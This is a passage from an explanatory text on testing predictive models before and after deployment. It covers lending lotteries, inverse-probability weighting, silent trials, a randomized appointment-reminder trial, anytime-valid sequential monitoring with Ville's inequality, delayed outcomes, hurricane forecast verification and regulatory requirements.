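The lender can estimate how often the applicants it refuses would default by approving a few of them at random. Suppose it declines 2,000 applicants this year, then approves 100 of them by lottery, and 30 of those default. Because the 100 are a random sample, the estimated default rate for all 2,000 is also 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

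Each of the 100 borrowers stands for 20 applicants. Inverse-probability weighting, the method used earlier to test a rule for placing refugees, extends this idea to unequal chances:

$$\text{estimated default rate}=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{approved}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of declined applicants, $p_i$ is applicant $i$'s chance of approval, and $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The lender might give 1,000 safer-looking applicants a 1 in 10 chance of approval and the other 1,000 a 1 in 50 chance. If 20 of the 100 safer borrowers and 8 of the 20 riskier ones default, the plain default rate is 28 in 120, or 23%. The formula counts each default among the safer borrowers 10 times and each among the riskier ones 50 times, which gives 600 defaults in 2,000, or 30%.

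As with reweighting old loans, the method fails if any chance is zero, and very small chances make the estimate unreliable. In this example, two-thirds of the estimate comes from only eight defaults.

With the earlier costs, lending to the 100 people chosen by the simple lottery costs 300 for the defaults, while refusing them would have cost 70. The lender therefore spends 230 on information that takes up to three years to arrive. It can use that information to narrow the earlier range of 4% to 64% for the default rate among all 25,000 applicants. If the 2,000 are typical of the 15,000 it refused, the rate is about 22%, with a range of roughly 17% to 27%.

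Sometimes an organization's ordinary routines already provide random variation. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) note that some loan officers, judges and doctors are more lenient than others. If the lender assigns applications to its officers at random, each officer gets the same mix of applicants, apart from chance. Suppose that for every 1,000 applications the officers produce these results:

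| Officer | Loans approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 24 |
| Lenient | 500 | 56 |

If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, the extra 200 loans led to 32 extra defaults. The people the two officers would disagree about therefore have a default rate of 16%.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare a model with human decisions, in a method called contraction. The lender takes the lenient officer's 500 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 200 that the model rates as riskiest. If 15 of the remaining 300 defaulted, the model would have had fewer defaults than the strict officer, who had 24 on the same number of loans. The lender doesn't have to guess whether any refused applicant would have repaid, but the comparison leaves out the 500 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

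Random variation can also reveal the effect of acting on a forecast. If Schmitt's fund always trades in proportion to its signal, it can't separate the effect of its trades from that of the signal. But if it varies the size of its trades at random, it can compare large and small trades after similar signals. Schmitt proves that an ordinary regression can then estimate the error in use if the effect is linear and the forecast covers a short period.

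For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, which gives randomly chosen groups of doctors or other carers access to the model. The researchers then compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, regardless of its accuracy. In the invented radiotherapy example, six-month survival would be about 60% without the model and 50% with it. Comparing the hospital's results before and after introducing the model would be less reliable, because other treatments may have changed at the same time.

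These methods still involve acting before knowing the outcome, but they do so for a limited number of people and are designed so that the results provide evidence about how later decisions will turn out. Pilots of a new model do the same.

### Should predictions decide what happens to people?

Some critics think the problem is more fundamental than missing data. Rona-Tas sees a paradox in prediction itself, because people predict the future in order to change it, but can predict it only to the extent that it can't be changed. For example, Chicago's police had a list of over 400 people whom an algorithm had identified as most likely to be involved in gun violence. If the list had been perfect and the police had used it to prevent every shooting, all its predictions would have been wrong. In fact it had little predictive accuracy, and gun violence rose after the police introduced it.

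Esposito and colleagues agree that the future is open, because it depends on decisions people haven't made yet. But they see a prediction's influence on events as useful. Their example is cancer medicine, where some genetic markers indicate whether a particular drug is likely to work for a patient. Such a marker shows what doctors could achieve by giving her the drug, rather than forecasting what will happen to her.

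This largely resolves Rona-Tas's paradox. A statement about what would follow from each available action can be correct whichever action people take, and the hospital needed this kind of statement for its asthma patients. Esposito and colleagues go further and suggest that algorithms can reveal structures of the future itself, whereas probabilities describe only what we know now. This claim is harder to accept, because algorithms also infer those structures from existing data. For example, evidence that a drug works for patients with a certain marker still has to come from patients who have already taken it.

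Wang and colleagues object to using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction, a narrower practice they call predictive optimization. They collected 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential, including systems for bail, hiring, child protection and lending. They raised seven objections, including that good predictions may not lead to good decisions and that the available data rarely match the people affected. They found at least partial or circumstantial evidence for every objection in each of the eight systems.

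They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, and that critics should not have to prove harm each time. In effect, they are asking for assurance beforehand about the effects of decisions as well as the accuracy of predictions. This standard is demanding, since they also acknowledge that an experiment on loan repayment would take years.

They also object that people's lives are hard to predict. They cite a study of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS had access to 137 features, but a simple formula with two features did nearly as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, also report that predictions about people's lives can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances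 in AI. They interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why.

Supporters of prediction reply that somebody has to decide, and that without a model it would usually be a person, who also makes mistakes. Rona-Tas himself cites a review of 136 studies comparing statistical models with trained experts, in which the experts did better in only 6% of the studies. He thinks the comparisons favoured the models because each had a single, well-defined outcome and nobody could act on the predictions. That is a fair objection to applying the results to lending or policing, but it doesn't show that experts would do better there.

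Bail is the best-known test of this reply. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared an algorithm with judges in New York City, using differences in leniency between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. In the simulation reported in the 2018 version, following the algorithm reduced crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to about 25% with no more people jailed, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to about 42% with no increase in crime. The researchers also found that judges seemed to treat noise as signal, as an overfitted model does.

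Bail suits this approach unusually well. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date by fleeing, so the effect of detention on that outcome is known in advance, and only the behaviour of released defendants needs predicting. Wang and colleagues doubt that many real decisions are so simple. They note that even in criminal justice, a higher bail amount can make reoffending more likely, and helping defendants get to court might work better than jailing those who seem likely to stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues give good evidence that an algorithm could improve on judges' current choices between release and detention, but their comparison can't show whether some form of help would be better than either.

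One alternative Wang and colleagues suggest is a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has a chance of getting a scarce place or grant. They don't recommend this for bail, where equal treatment matters more. Our lender could use a lottery for applicants close to its threshold, for example by approving a random half of those with a predicted risk between 6% and 12%. The model barely distinguishes between these applicants, so the lender would lose little by choosing at random, and the outcomes would show whether the threshold is in the right place.

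## Putting a model into use in stages and monitoring it

The lender can choose how many applicants a new model affects before the first results arrive. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, an article on AI in women's health, recommends that hospitals introduce models in stages and decide beforehand when to suspend them. For the lender, the stages could be:

1. **Silent running.** The model makes a prediction for every new application. The lender stores it, and the loan officers decide without seeing it.
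2. **Randomized pilot.** A lottery sends some applications to the model and others to the officers.
3. **Wider release.** The model handles a growing share of applications. The lender has written down which result will make it stop.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Missing or late data, different applicants and, once outcomes arrive, lower accuracy | Staff time, and any benefit the model would have brought meanwhile | Outcomes of applicants the officers refuse, and all effects of acting on the predictions |
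| Randomized pilot | Whether using the model leads to better results | Bad decisions on a limited number of applications | Rare failures, small differences, and effects that appear only at full scale |
| Wider release | Rarer failures, and changes over time | Every bad decision until the alarm | Harm that appears late or that nobody measures |

Running a model silently, with its predictions hidden from doctors, can expose a complete failure without harming anyone. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its C-statistic fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the C-statistic was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of data from silent running.

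*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as the C-statistic, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients.

In a pilot, the lender can compare profit per application between the group decided by loan officers and the group decided by the model. A refused applicant brings in nothing in either group, so the lender doesn't need to know whether she would have repaid. But small pilots are imprecise. If 10% of the officers' loans default and 8% of the model's do, a pilot with 500 loans in each group would measure the difference to within about 3.5 percentage points. The lender would need about 3,200 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

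A staged release can also serve as an experiment. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start using the model one after another, in random order, until all have it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the protocol for such a trial at several hospitals. A lender with 40 branches could switch ten to the model every three months and compare the branches using it with those still waiting.

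### Predicting missed hospital appointments

In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which outpatients at the University Hospital of Zurich would miss an MRI scan or cancel with less than two days' notice. They used appointments from 2015 to 2021, when the no-show rate was 16.6%. On a random fifth of the appointments, held back from fitting, the model's C-statistic was 0.65.

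They then ran the model silently for 13 months on 5,882 new appointments, and the C-statistic fell to 0.61. Changes in the records explain part of the drop. The most informative sign of a no-show had been the lack of a recorded reason for the appointment. Appointments without one made up 13–15% of the total from 2015 to 2019, but only 5–6% by the time of the trial that followed.

On Mondays and Thursdays for nine months in 2023, a staff member phoned high-risk patients, chosen by lottery, to remind them of their appointments. The high-risk patients not chosen on those days served as controls.

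| Group | Appointments | No-show rate |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 460 | 22.0% |
| Everyone called | 274 | 21.9% |
| Called and answered | 158 | 18.4% |
| Called but didn't answer | 116 | 26.7% |

The model identified patients with above-average risk, but phoning them made no measurable difference. The 95% range for the effect is about ±6 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The comparison also wasn't fully random, because high-risk patients identified on other days went straight into the control group.

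McMahon and colleagues see some promise in the lower no-show rate among patients who answered. This is weak evidence that the calls worked, because people who answer the phone may be more likely to turn up anyway. If the calls had helped those who answered and made no difference to those who didn't, the whole group should have missed fewer appointments than the controls.

### Why repeated checks mislead

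The owner of a model in use will want to check its results often, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the lender tests after every 100 loans whether the error rate has changed, using all the results so far and an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in five tests is about 14%. It would be 23% ($1-0.95^5$) if each test used only new loans, but it is lower here because successive tests share much of their data. With 20 tests the chance is about 25%, and a lender who never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm.

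Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated monitoring with a method that should raise a false alarm 10% of the time. It did when they checked once, but when they checked continually as the data came in, the false alarm rate soon exceeded 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the looks, for example 1% for each of five. This keeps the total within 5% but makes real changes harder to detect, because it ignores the overlap between looks. The lender also has to fix the number of looks in advance or give later ones ever smaller shares.

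### A test that stays valid at every look

A better method is to keep a running score. The lender starts at 1 and updates the score whenever it learns the outcome of a loan:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\times\begin{cases}0.12/0.08=1.5 & \text{if the model was wrong}\\ 0.88/0.92\approx 0.957 & \text{if it was right}\end{cases}$$

The lender raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20. Each multiplier is the probability of a result at a 12% error rate, which the lender wants to detect, divided by its probability at the 8% rate from the lender's test.

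| Loans with known outcomes | Score if 8% are errors | Score if 12% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 6.7 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 17.5 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 45 |

If the true error is 8%, the average multiplier for the next loan is

$$0.08\times\frac{0.12}{0.08}+0.92\times\frac{0.88}{0.92}=0.12+0.88=1$$

The score therefore stays at 1 on average, and the average falls if the error rate is lower. Suppose the lender freezes the score when it first reaches 20. The average still can't exceed 1. Because the score is never negative, reaching 20 more than 1 time in 20 would push the average above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the lender checks the score. This result is Ville's inequality.

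To see how quickly the test works, take logarithms. At an error rate of 12%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

$$0.12\ln 1.5+0.88\ln 0.957\approx 0.0095$$

per loan. It has to reach $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 300 loans. Bad luck can delay the alarm, and about one time in eight it takes more than 600.

Larger changes are quicker to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also found for a related method. An error rate of 20% would trigger the alarm after about 70 loans, but a rate of 10% would take more than 5,000 because the multipliers are designed for 12%. A lender that wants to detect a rise to 10% can use multipliers of 0.10/0.08 and 0.90/0.92, which reduce the wait to about 1,200 loans.

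The test is also slow if the model works well at first and then gets worse. After 1,000 loans with an 8% error rate, the score is about 0.0002. It would then take about 1,200 loans at a 12% error rate for the score to reach 20. To detect late changes sooner, the lender can start a new score every month and keep the old ones running. A false alarm will then come eventually, but Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result which implies that the average time to one would be at least 20 months.

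The lender also doesn't know the old error rate exactly. Its test gave 8%, with a 95% range of 6.8% to 9.2%. If the true rate had been 9.2% all along, the score would reach 20 about a third of the time even though the model's accuracy hadn't changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this by calculating an upper limit for the old error rate and a lower limit for the new one that stays valid however often it is checked. They raise the alarm only if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The lender could do something similar by using 9.2% instead of 8% in the multipliers and raising the threshold to 40. The total chance of a false alarm would again be about 5%, but detecting an error rate of 12% would take about 850 loans.

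Their method detects harmful changes in the data, whereas many earlier tests looked for any change. In one experiment, they gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only one kind of distortion, which moved the digits within the image, consistently made the network less accurate, though to people it was arguably the mildest. A test for any change could have flagged harmless distortions too.

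The benchmark has to be calculated from the same kind of cases the lender is monitoring. The original 8% includes errors on people the model would refuse, so it suits silent running. After release, the lender sees outcomes only for the people the model approves, unless it also approves some of the others by lottery. On the held-back loans each model would have approved, the error rate was 4.4% for the bolder model and 8.2% for the cautious one. With the 8% benchmark, the test above would therefore be nearly right for the cautious model but would not detect a doubling of the bolder model's error rate.

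### Judging forecasters by their forecasts

The score depends only on what the model predicted and what happened next. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging forecasters in general this way, and called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". The assessment doesn't depend on how the forecaster arrived at its forecasts or what it would have forecast if events had gone differently. Wald's method, by contrast, averages over all the data a procedure might have received.

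In these terms, the lender's score compares two forecasters, one who gives every prediction an 8% chance of being wrong and one who gives it a 12% chance. The score is the probability the second forecaster gave to the whole sequence of results, divided by the probability the first gave.

The forecasters can also give each case a different probability. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) uses this to test a correction proposed from knowledge of the subject. If the lender expects the default rate to rise from 10% to 15%, it can test a model corrected for this against the original. If the corrected model's score reaches 20, the outcomes support it over the original, but they don't prove that 15% is the right figure. Choi points out that the logarithm of this score equals the accumulated difference between the two models' log scores, a standard measure of forecasting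 that many analysts already record.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates two ways in which a loan model can go wrong. The models predict which US homeowners will pay off a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more people do so, but the model may still be right about who is most likely to. Suppose the odds of early repayment are 0.04 for one loan and 0.01 for another. If exactly one of the two borrowers repays early, the chance that it is the first is

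$$\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.01}=80\%$$

If a fall in interest rates triples both odds, the figure is still 80%. Xu therefore checks which loans were repaid early, given how many were, and monitors the number of early repayments separately.

On data from January 2016 to August 2025, the monitor for the number of loans repaid early raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model refitted every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main test of how well the models' scores predicted which loans would be repaid early never raised an alarm. A second test, designed to find changes partway through, signalled in April 2018 that the unchanged model's scores had become less informative. An error in the predicted number calls for an adjustment to the overall level, while less informative scores are a reason to review the model.

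Xu also studied why the refitted model's C-statistic varied from month to month. Simulations in which the link between scores and repayment never changed reproduced 70% of the variance, with a 95% range of 48% to 100%. A manager who reacted to every dip would therefore mostly be reacting to chance and changes in the mix of loans.

### When a default takes a year to appear

All these tests need outcomes. Suppose the lender's cautious model approves 100 loans a month, its error rate has risen from 8% to 12%, and defaults take a year to appear. The lender still needs about 300 loans with known outcomes to detect the rise, but it gets the first outcome after 12 months and the 300th after 15. By then it has made 1,500 loans, with about 60 more errors than expected. If outcomes were immediate, it would detect the rise after three months and about 12 extra errors.

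A slower release reduces the number of errors but lengthens the wait:

| Loans the model approves each month | Months until the alarm | Loans made by then | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 60 |
| 25 | 24 | 600 | 24 |
| 10 | 42 | 420 | 17 |

Cutting the number of loans from 100 a month to 25 avoids 36 errors and delays the alarm by nine months. Cutting it further to 10 avoids only seven more errors and delays the alarm by another year and a half. If the model is better than the officers, the lender also loses the benefit of using it more widely in the meantime.

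Late outcomes can also cause false alarms. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves for a related test that delays don't affect the guarantee if they are unrelated to the outcomes. Loans don't meet this condition, because defaults show up sooner than full repayments. If the lender updated the score as soon as it learned each result, the first results would all be defaults. Eight of them would raise the score to $1.5^8$, or about 26, and trigger the alarm even if the model was working well. The lender can prevent this by scoring every loan at the same age, for example on its first anniversary, and calculating its benchmark the same way.

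Early signs of trouble, such as a missed second payment, appear before a default but don't always lead to one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small number of true outcomes to correct many that a model has estimated, and keeps the limit on false alarms. The lender's true outcomes would mostly come from older loans, so the correction could be wrong if a recession changed how often missed payments led to default.

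### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts are much easier to check against outcomes than loan predictions. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm every six hours, up to five days ahead, so the outcome is known within a week. People may evacuate because of a forecast, but that doesn't affect the storm. The center publishes a report on the accuracy of its forecasts each year.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain the scoring. After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's path and measure how far the forecast positions were from it. They then compare the error with that of a baseline that uses only typical past storms and the storm's recent behaviour:

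$$\text{skill}=100\times\frac{\text{baseline error}-\text{forecast error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

This accounts for some seasons being easier to predict than others. When the center compares models, it scores them on the same set of forecasts.

The National Hurricane Center introduced AI models in stages. Hogsett says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the center tested them thoroughly before using them for operational decisions. In 2025 forecasters began to consult them alongside the older models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere.

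Google DeepMind's model had already done well in tests on past storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), which summarizes a paper published in *Nature* that August.

Its later real-time record has been just as impressive. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did better from two to five days ahead. (Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but that was no longer true at every lead time.) Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September 2026 it predicted paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were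 about equal on wind strength.

Public scoring also exposes weak models. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an AI model from the European weather centre predicted hurricanes' paths very well in 2025 but showed no skill at predicting their strength. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that reduced the strength error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. Forecasters should find out fairly soon whether it works as well on new storms.

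Average error doesn't measure everything that matters in a forecast. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest path errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around while the official ones moved steadily east. People planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours, so the hurricane center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its official forecasts steady.

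A season also contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, three of which reached the highest category. Forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong together, so one season provides little evidence of how accurate forecasts are for the most extreme storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) notes the concern that AI models succeed mainly in conditions that were common in their training data. It compares three of them with a leading physics-based system on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models already in operational use outperformed that system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than across the globe.

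### What the rules require before and after release

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release and, under Article 72, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. EU law on medical devices similarly requires a clinical evaluation before sale and surveillance afterwards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes many medical devices before sale, and manufacturers must later report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

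Authorization doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has tested a device in a trial like the one in Zurich. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. The researchers found registered prospective trials for 2.5% of the devices and evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three. They searched one trial register and one publication database, so they may have missed some studies.

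*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but seldom specify what to measure, how often to check, which result should trigger action, or who is responsible. In one set of frameworks for introducing AI, 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after release. A hospital or lender will often have to decide these details of monitoring itself. It should do so before release, because people who have already seen a bad result may choose criteria that excuse it.
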